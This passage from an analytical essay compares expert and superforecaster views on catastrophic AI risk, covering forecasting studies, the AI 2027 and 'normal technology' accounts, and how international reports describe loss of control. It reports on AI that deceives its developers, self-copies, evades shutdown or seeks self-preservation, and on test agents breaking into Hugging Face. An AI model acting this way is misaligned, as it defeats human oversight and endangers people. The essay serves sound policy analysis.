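The two sides could agree on all five numbers and still be 94 points apart, because they disagree about how the numbers fit together.

The participants also disagreed about evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict anything and wanted real examples. Both positions are reasonable. A chain of plausible steps can easily contain a false one, but waiting for examples works badly if the first clear example is the catastrophe.

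The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. The median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group, who expected most of the danger before 2100. These figures deserve less weight than the others because nobody can check a forecast over 1,000 years and the question combines very low well-being with extinction. They do suggest that many sceptics think AI is dangerous but expect the danger to develop slowly.

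The sides may also be closer on policy than one would expect from their estimates. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying should lead to the same response. Some of these participants gave similar advice despite very different estimates, unlike the two dam engineers, who had matching estimates but gave opposite advice.

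### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two publications from April 2025 set out the rival accounts at length. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario. AI agents become good enough at programming to do AI research, which speeds it up, and within about a year a leading company has systems far beyond human ability. Its staff find signs that the AI is deceiving them. In one ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

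In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products. They argue that the last step takes decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect companies to control AI with familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They also argue that a system that misreads its instructions in small jobs is unlikely to get an important one.

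These accounts differ on most of the points that divided the participants. In *AI 2027*, the crucial change happens inside one company, before the wider economy has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI gains power mainly as people put it to use, so slow adoption offers protection.

Later in 2025, some of the authors on both sides wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can, and that if strong AGI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They accepted that it might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing.

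This was progress, because the authors now share a conditional statement in place of two slogans. They still disagree about how likely strong AGI is in the next few years. That disagreement is partly structural, not just about the value of a parameter, because someone who thinks AI research will be slow to automate will read the same benchmark result differently from someone who thinks AI will speed up its own development.

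### Tools and agents

The collaboration recruited people with strong views. Field surveyed a broader group, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Of these, 111 (about 10%) took part, rating their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this viewpoint "AI as a controllable tool". Respondents with the other viewpoint, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and they thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

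These clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit either. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

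Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, and opinions barely changed. The collaboration is a stronger test because its sceptics spent weeks on these arguments. Their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

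People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer the survey, and only 87 respondents reached its last third. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Their answers were far from those of academics. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.3 for the claim that we can always turn AI off, while academics averaged 2.9. A group this small, drawn mostly from one fellowship, can't show how typical those answers are of safety researchers.

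### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Experts may expect different futures because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disputes over AI's economic effects are mainly about capability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and concluded that the disputes are mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy. The UN's scientific panel on AI cites their study.

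They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy, first with no conditions and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers then used variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of outcomes is, as the average squared distance from the mean. For an outcome *Y* and a scenario *S*:

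Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The total variance equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of the scenarios' means. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance and would bring average growth of 4% a year, with a variance of 4. Without it, growth would average 2% a year, with a variance of 1.

- Within scenarios: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.
- The overall mean is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4.
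- Between scenarios: 0.2 × (4 − 2.4)² + 0.8 × (2 − 2.4)² = 0.64.
- The total is 2.24, so about 71% of it lies within scenarios.

Karger and colleagues split each part again, separating each forecaster's own uncertainty from differences among forecasters. These are the shares for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
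| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is each economist's own stated uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between economists, 16.1 points out of 16.4, is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The same was true of forecasts of the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios made up about 40% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios made up 0.2%.

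Karger and colleagues warn that respondents may have imagined different things under the same label. If one economist imagined a much more capable "rapid" AI than another did, their disagreement about capability would look like a disagreement about effects. Another limitation is that the calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which economists disagreed about most. The published quartiles suggest that separating them would move roughly 2 of the 16 points, too few to reverse the result.

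The result may also not apply to catastrophic risk. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall, so the probability an economist gave each scenario made little difference to the overall forecast. Those probabilities would matter far more to someone who expected one scenario to end in extinction. Even so, the pattern was similar in 2023, when the sceptics and the concerned participants nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about its consequences.

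### Newer panels and misbehaving agents

Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

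The experts and the superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Yet about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, so people who think AI will be more important need not think it more dangerous. The published summary includes no question about catastrophe.

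*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave their judgements over several rounds. According to MIT Sloan, they assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI for 2025 to 2030, once assuming business as usual and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts who disagree about how well society will respond can therefore answer on the same assumptions. But the five-year horizon leaves out most of the period that the sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about.

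Forecasting accuracy so far doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and experts' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

Other events besides the finding about copying and shutdown would also have moved the sceptics in 2023. Two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. An AI that influenced an election on its own would have had a similar effect.

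In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. The break-in is the kind of real example the sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't by itself show that AI can copy itself or evade shutdown. It is still unknown whether it has changed their minds, because the survey of experts and superforecasters ended in May and the Delphi study came out in early June, both before the break-in.

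Their earlier answers suggest that some would not change their views much. In 2023, a sceptic with the alias James said that even the full finding would not be very alarming, because the abilities might barely meet the definition, AI would not necessarily use them to harm anyone, and people would probably respond with better safeguards. A concerned participant who expects companies to hurry would dispute the point about safeguards, however many incidents they both read about.

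## How the first international AI assessments report disagreement

Two international groups of experts published assessments of AI in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), released in February, is the second full edition in a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In July, a panel of 40 scientists and other experts established by the UN General Assembly in 2025 released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

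Bengio and colleagues usually explain why experts differ, but not who holds each view or how many do. The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific "consensus and disagreements", but it states only a few disagreements, none of them about losing control of AI.

### Who is responsible for the text

More than 100 experts contributed to the February report. A writing team of over 30 people had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft went to senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Unlike at the IPCC, governments could not change the summary line by line.

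The authors add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. This was probably unavoidable, because the contributors disagree widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, was a senior adviser. Arvind Narayanan was also a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, was one of the writers. A reader can't tell which sentences Hinton or Narayanan would reject.

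The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March 2026 and finished within three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe their findings as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The panel does half of what Beatty and Moore proposed for committees, because its members accept a common position but don't tell readers how far each of them agrees with it.

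| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers, with over 100 contributors in all | 40 panel members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers | Appoint the panel through the General Assembly |
| Final responsibility | The chair | The panel |
| Wider outside consultation | Before publication | Planned for after publication |
| Signed dissents | None | None |
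| Defined confidence scale | None | None |

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it.

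Identifying these three points of disagreement is much more useful than saying that experts differ, because a government can look for evidence on each one. The points also overlap with what divided the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The main omission is the sceptics' argument that even a very capable AI would find it difficult to kill everyone.

The report does not indicate how many experts are on each side. "Some" and "others" could mean an even split or one dissenter in fifty. The chapter on capabilities includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, but the report gives no probabilities for loss of control. The sceptics' reasons take up one sentence, while several pages explain how an AI might acquire the wrong goals and the means to pursue them.

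A footnote further limits the section to "active" loss of control, in which AI undermines human oversight. This leaves out "passive" loss, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they no longer govern the outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from the previous year, counts both as loss of control. People who expect a slow handover have a different model of the catastrophe, which the report covers only partly, in a section on human autonomy.

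The UN panel does not define loss of control or mention that experts dispute it. It writes that as systems gain more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and cites no source. In a later section it cites a theoretical paper from 2015 for the claim that reliable methods of keeping control are underdeveloped. Many sceptics in the 2023 project doubted this kind of theoretical evidence.

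The two groups also describe similar evidence differently. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems do not consistently show the relevant abilities in real use, and that in laboratory tests they typically fail in basic ways or are caught. The UN panel writes that deception by AI is "increasingly observed in practice". The panel cites a 2024 survey in that passage, which is older than the February report, so new evidence may not explain the difference.

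In section 4.1 the UN panel gives seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, biological misuse and environmental effects, but not loss of control. This omission could lead a minister to think the science on loss of control is settled, although five months earlier Bengio and colleagues had called the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". In the panel's defence, its most careful statements are about methods rather than probabilities. It writes that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, which a sceptic could accept.

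### The pace of progress

Bengio and colleagues come closest to naming rival models when they discuss the pace of progress. They include four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed with expert advice.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment drops | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
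| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Current methods still improve, with lower returns | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power, data and methods keep improving | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Equal to people or better at cognitive work | Breakthroughs, and AI that helps to develop AI | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

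Each scenario comes with a cause that explains why someone might expect it. The authors consider all four plausible but assign no probabilities, because they found little agreement on which is most likely. A government deciding whether to prepare for a stall or a surge therefore gets no estimate of how likely each one is.

Elsewhere, the chapter does give odds for one important question: whether AI progress will speed up so much that two years bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study, the median forecast was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Most of the gap closes under that assumption, so whether AI can do month-long research may well be a crux of the disagreement.

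The UN panel describes a single path. It expects larger models and early agents in the short term, networks of agents in the medium term, and "self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration in the long term. It gives no dates for these stages and mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles. Its list of trajectories does not include the possibility that progress stalls.

Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software task an AI agent can complete was doubling about every seven months. The panel has newer evidence, a chart in which the doubling time has fallen to 4.6 months since October 2024. An agent that can do half an hour of a programmer's work needs a little over six doublings to reach a 40-hour week, which takes about 44 months at the slower rate and 29 at the faster one. This 15-month difference comes from a disagreement about a parameter. Whether the doubling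 will stop is a structural disagreement, and no estimate of the current rate can settle it.

Some of the forecasts in the February report were soon out of date. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July the UN panel reported a best score of 88% on the benchmark's three main tiers, which include much harder problems. This result rules out a stall before 2026 and weakens the case for a slowdown, but the panel does not relate its figures to the OECD's scenarios.

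### Jobs and productivity

Both groups discuss economists' disagreements at some length but explain them in opposite ways. Bengio and colleagues attribute many of the disputes to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. Economists who doubt this expect modest effects, and those who believe it expect much lower wages and employment. The UN panel writes in a footnote that the debate is "about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances".

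The footnote relies on the survey by Karger and colleagues, which came out after the February report's cut-off for evidence. Both explanations may be right over different periods, since economists could largely agree about AI in 2030 and still disagree about what it will eventually do. But a government would want to know which explanation applies to its decision, because better tests of AI would help resolve a dispute about capability, while a dispute about effects requires better data on hiring and wages. Neither group mentions the conflict, although Bengio led one and co-leads the other.

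The UN panel also treats rival models as points on one scale. It writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude", and lists them in turn:

- a cautious estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years
- estimates that output will be 5% to 7% higher over the same period
- a model of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply
- the median from the survey by Karger and colleagues, 1.2% a year

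The automation model is a different account of how an economy works, not a higher estimate of the same quantity. The last figure, 1.2% a year, is also hard to compare with the others because the panel describes it in two ways. The main text calls it AI's contribution to productivity, but in the footnote it is total productivity growth, which includes every other improvement that firms make. A reader who overlooks "a year" might also think it close to the cautious estimate, though it adds up to about 13% over a decade. The panel does better in section 4.1, where it explains that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks.

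The panel interprets conflicting evidence on employment too quickly. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. However, Bengio and colleagues cite a national study of the United States that also found no effect on overall employment. The results may differ more because some studies cover all workers and others only the youngest than because the countries differ.

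### Disputes that appear in one place and not in another

The UN panel states a disagreement most clearly in a box about elections. The box describes cloned voices that told voters to stay at home, and a presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled because of digital interference. Test accounts had reportedly seen one candidate's content several times more often than a rival's, though the platform disputed this. The panel writes that some experts associate cases like these with interference by AI and that others "contest that characterization". Earlier in the document, it refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes" without mentioning the dispute. An official who reads only the earlier passage would not learn that experts contest the claim.

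The panel's statements on regulation are also in tension. In one section it writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist and the open question is how to apply them. In another it calls the existing instruments fragmented and insufficient. Both positions could be defended, but they would lead a government to different priorities. Members with different views may have drafted the two passages, or the panel may have run out of time to reconcile them.

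The panel uses a typology for open models, which developers let others download and modify. A table sorts AI models into four degrees of openness, with one row showing how much control each degree gives outsiders and another showing how far the developer can prevent misuse. Supporters of open models can point to the row on control and critics to the row on misuse. As with IPBES's lists, both sides can accept the table without agreeing on which row should matter more.

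### What changed between editions

The International AI Safety Report has gradually said less about its own contributors' disagreements. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had a page headed "Differing views" where members of the advisory panel could have their objections noted, as Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists no such page in its contents, but its contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the 2026 edition, they say only that they "differ on some points", and the same sentence goes on to say what they all believe.

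The 2025 edition also includes a signed, first-person note by Bengio. After writing ended but before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio wrote in the note that o3 had passed a reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach. A signed note is a quick way to correct an agreed text, and it shows readers that a named expert has changed their mind. The series has since issued updates between annual editions, starting with *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October 2025.

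The 2026 report made the disagreements about AI itself more specific by adding the OECD's scenarios and new forecasts. It also narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel would cover broader questions. This division is sensible, but it separates two camps that disagree about which dangers matter most. Researchers who think today's harms deserve more attention than a future loss of control will find those harms covered mainly in the UN document, which reports, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Neither group discusses which concern should come first.

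### Support and opposition

The United States has been the main opponent of the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach and argued that governing AI is not the UN's job. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

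The United States has also left the list of governments that nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report. It was one of 30 in 2025, and the other 29 have stayed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Many American researchers still contributed. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, so the government with the most influence over the technology formally backs neither assessment. Its objection is about who should assess AI, not what the evidence shows, and neither report mentions it.

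The United States did not identify any error in the panel's findings in its objection. A fairer criticism is that the panel sometimes goes beyond its mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For instance, it writes that the most urgent change governments need to make is to regulate the design of persuasive systems instead of the content they produce. Members may have disagreed with that, but they had no way to record their disagreement in the text.

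Supporters emphasise the panel's independence and breadth. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first global and fully independent scientific body to help close the AI knowledge gap. A commentary from Shanghai, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), notes that the report's authors come from all five of the UN's regional groups. This breadth is an advantage because most research on AI's effects concerns rich, English-speaking countries. It also makes agreement harder to reach in three months, which may explain why so many disputes are missing from the report.

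Bengio gave the best defence of the International AI Safety Report in the foreword to the interim edition. He argued that because experts disagree, the report should analyse their differences, which helps governments decide and shows researchers what to study. The 2026 edition does this well for the pace of progress and fairly well for loss of control, where a reader can at least see what each side expects.

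The UN panel can still do the same. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release, and before then it plans to consult outside experts and publish shorter thematic briefs. Proposed subjects include child safety, the environment, and whether governance instruments work. Loss of control is not on that list either, though the panel describes it as open.

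## Applying these methods to catastrophic AI risk

If the UN panel writes a brief on loss of control, it will have to report disagreement as wide as that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. After eight weeks of argument, the median sceptic in that study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The panel could report those two figures with any of the methods other assessment bodies use, and a minister would learn something different from each.

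### Pooling the two medians

An analyst who gives the two groups equal weight still has to choose a formula.

- Arithmetic mean: (0.0012 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10%.
- Geometric mean of odds: the odds are 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012 and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to a probability of about 1.7%.

The choice of formula changes the answer sixfold, from 1.7% to 10%. Neither figure represents either group's view, since 10% is more than 80 times the median sceptic's estimate and 1.7% is less than a tenth of the median concerned participant's. Equal weights are also hard to defend, because the project deliberately made the two groups the same size.

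The formula makes no difference to some decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a safety measure would remove a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. The table gives the average cost per death prevented if the measure costs $100 billion or $20 trillion.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death at $100 billion | Cost per death at $20 trillion |
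|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | 96,000 | $1.0 million | $208 million |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | 1.4 million | $73,000 | $15 million |
| 10% (arithmetic mean) | 8 million | $12,000 | $2.5 million |
| 20% (median concerned participant) | 16 million | $6,300 | $1.3 million |

American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By that standard the $100 billion measure is worth buying in every row of the table, so there is no need to pool the estimates. The $20 trillion measure is worth buying at 10% but not at 1.7%, so an official who received only the pooled number wouldn't know that the analyst's pooling formula had decided the answer. The table also assumes that the measure works equally well whichever group is right, an assumption the two dam engineers would have rejected for a higher wall.

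### A tree built from the four disagreements

A panel could build a logic tree that branches on each of the four main disagreements between the two groups. The probabilities below are illustrative. They reproduce the two medians, but no participant supplied them.

| Fork | Sceptical value | Concerned value |
|---|---|---|
| AI far exceeds people in every relevant way well before 2100 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
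| If so, some of it has goals that could lead to extinction | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| If so, society fails to stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| If so, it can kill everyone or cause a permanent collapse | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All four together | 0.12% | 20% |

Each fork has two options, so the tree has 16 paths. With a weight of one half on every option, the mean is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.4, or 3.6%, and the median path gives about 1.6%.

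The tree can show which dispute affects the mean most. If research settled the dispute about goals, the mean would become 0.9% or 6.3%, depending on who was right. Settling the dispute about society's response would move it only to 2.4% or 4.8%. With probabilities from real participants, a sponsor could use this comparison to decide which research to fund.

Giving each side half the weight at every fork, however, assumes that the four disputes are unrelated, and 14 of the 16 paths then mix sceptical and concerned opinions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own account and *AI 2027* as coherent worldviews, and warn that combining parts of each risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". If the opinions do belong together in this way, only the all-sceptical and all-concerned paths deserve weight, and the mean goes back up to 10%. Field found that experts'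 beliefs cluster, but at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with a statement from each cluster. A fair answer therefore probably lies between 3.6% and 10%, and the panel would have to choose a figure in that range.

Some sceptics doubt that an argument with many steps helps to predict anything, and the tree can't express this objection. They object to multiplying four guesses together, not to the size of any one guess. If the panel lowered the probabilities to accommodate them, it would wrongly record them as trusting the calculation and getting a small answer. The panel could add a fork at the start for whether to trust the chain, but the "no" branch would still need a probability, and these sceptics reject the method for producing one.

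Some concerned participants would reject the tree for a different reason. They think survival requires many things to go right, so a single chain of events ending in disaster leaves out other ways disaster could happen.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people concerned about AI risk use long arguments because they expect a break with the past and have to explain it, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The reply is somewhat persuasive, though it applies less to an argument whose conclusion still holds when one of its steps fails.

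### What four other methods would print

With a *fixed question*, the panel would ask for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and report one range, from 0.12% to 20%. The collaboration defined the term as extinction, or at least a million years with a population below 1 million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. One commenter estimated that this definition covers only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expect, because an AI that seized power might run a growing economy and leave some people alive. The estimates also depend on wording. When the researchers asked about the chance that more than 60% of people would die within five years before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 6.4%, compared with 1.7% for the original question.

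A *typology* could use Field's two viewpoints, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and supporters of each could accept the resulting table. In the survey, 37% of respondents agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that advanced ones will develop drives such as self-preservation. At least 12% therefore agreed with neither statement, and the table would leave them out. It also would not help a minister judge which viewpoint is right.

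The *confidence rating* would be short. An author following the IPCC's guidance might write, "AI could cause an existential catastrophe this century (limited evidence, low agreement)." An IPBES author would label the same sentence "inconclusive". Readers wouldn't learn that one group's estimate is over 160 times the other's, or why. Some would take "inconclusive" to mean they can safely wait.

A *signed dissent* would let at least one side state its view in its own words. AI already has a partial example in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers can see exactly how far the disagreement extends. But a dissent needs a majority text, and a panel of 11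 sceptics and 11 concerned participants has no majority. If a 23rd member were added to break the tie, whoever appointed that member would decide which side wrote the main report.

### A model-by-model report

A panel could instead keep the accounts of catastrophic AI risk separate and have the supporters of each one answer the same questions: what they claim, what evidence they have, what they predict will happen by a stated date, what would count against their account, and which policies follow from it. The panel would then list the policies that follow from every account.

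Much of the material for such a comparison already exists. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, gives the two sides' own comparison of their forecasts, and each side has written further defences. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out the first account from the position of a sceptic who takes it seriously. The table is a short version of what a panel might print. Neither side has published a full list of what would change its mind, so parts of the row on that question are inferred from their arguments.

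| | Superintelligence account | Normal-technology account |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | AI will automate AI research, progress will then speed up sharply, and systems far beyond human ability will follow | AI has its effects when people use it, and use spreads slowly, which leaves many chances to steer it |
| Main evidence | The length of software task AI can finish has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024 | Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change how people work |
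| Prediction with a date | Strong AGI, which can do nearly everything people can, is more likely than not by 2035 | No strong AGI by 2035, and many jobs in which people beat the best AI for at least 50 years |
| What would count against it | AI does most of the work of AI research and progress still levels off | Companies build and deploy strong AGI within the decade |
| Policies that follow | Solve alignment before strong AGI arrives, because other controls will fail | Adapt laws and institutions as effects appear, and control AI without relying on alignment |

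Both groups of authors support independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for any company secretly speeding up AI research. A minister could adopt these measures without deciding which group is right.

The row of dated predictions would do little over the next few years to show which account is right. In July 2025, several authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently.

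That shared forecast is already in doubt. Williams reports that AI systems produced a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, then proved the Riemann hypothesis. The forecasters could reply that a person took part in the second proof, or that they didn't mean to include mathematics in science. Even so, progress in mathematics has been faster than either side's wording suggests. If a report printed the forecast, readers could count it against both sides.

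Narayanan and Kapoor would not treat the proofs as evidence against their account, because it is about how slowly people adopt AI, not what AI can do. They have written that people shouldn't become more sceptical of their view after a breakthrough, or more sympathetic to it after a disappointing product. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. This position is consistent, but it means the panel has to ask them for tests based on use, such as how many firms hand over a whole job to AI by a certain year.

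### How the format would handle one new finding

The best recent evidence is about whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks, with unusual access to Anthropic, on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

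A panel could set this figure against the rival models in Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes four:

- *Explosion*: AI does more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- *Fizzle*: AI does more and more of the research, but the gains shrink and progress levels off.
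- *Amdahl's law*: some tasks resist automation and hold back all the others.
- *Expanding pie*: people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, research would go 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast if AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. If AI did half the work, research would go twice as fast, which matches METR's estimate. The speedup would stay at 2 until AI took over new tasks, and reaching 10 would require AI to do 90% of the work. Under the explosion model, the speedup reaches 2 early on and soon passes 10 and then 100. METR's estimate therefore fits both models, and only the pace of research a year or two later could distinguish them.

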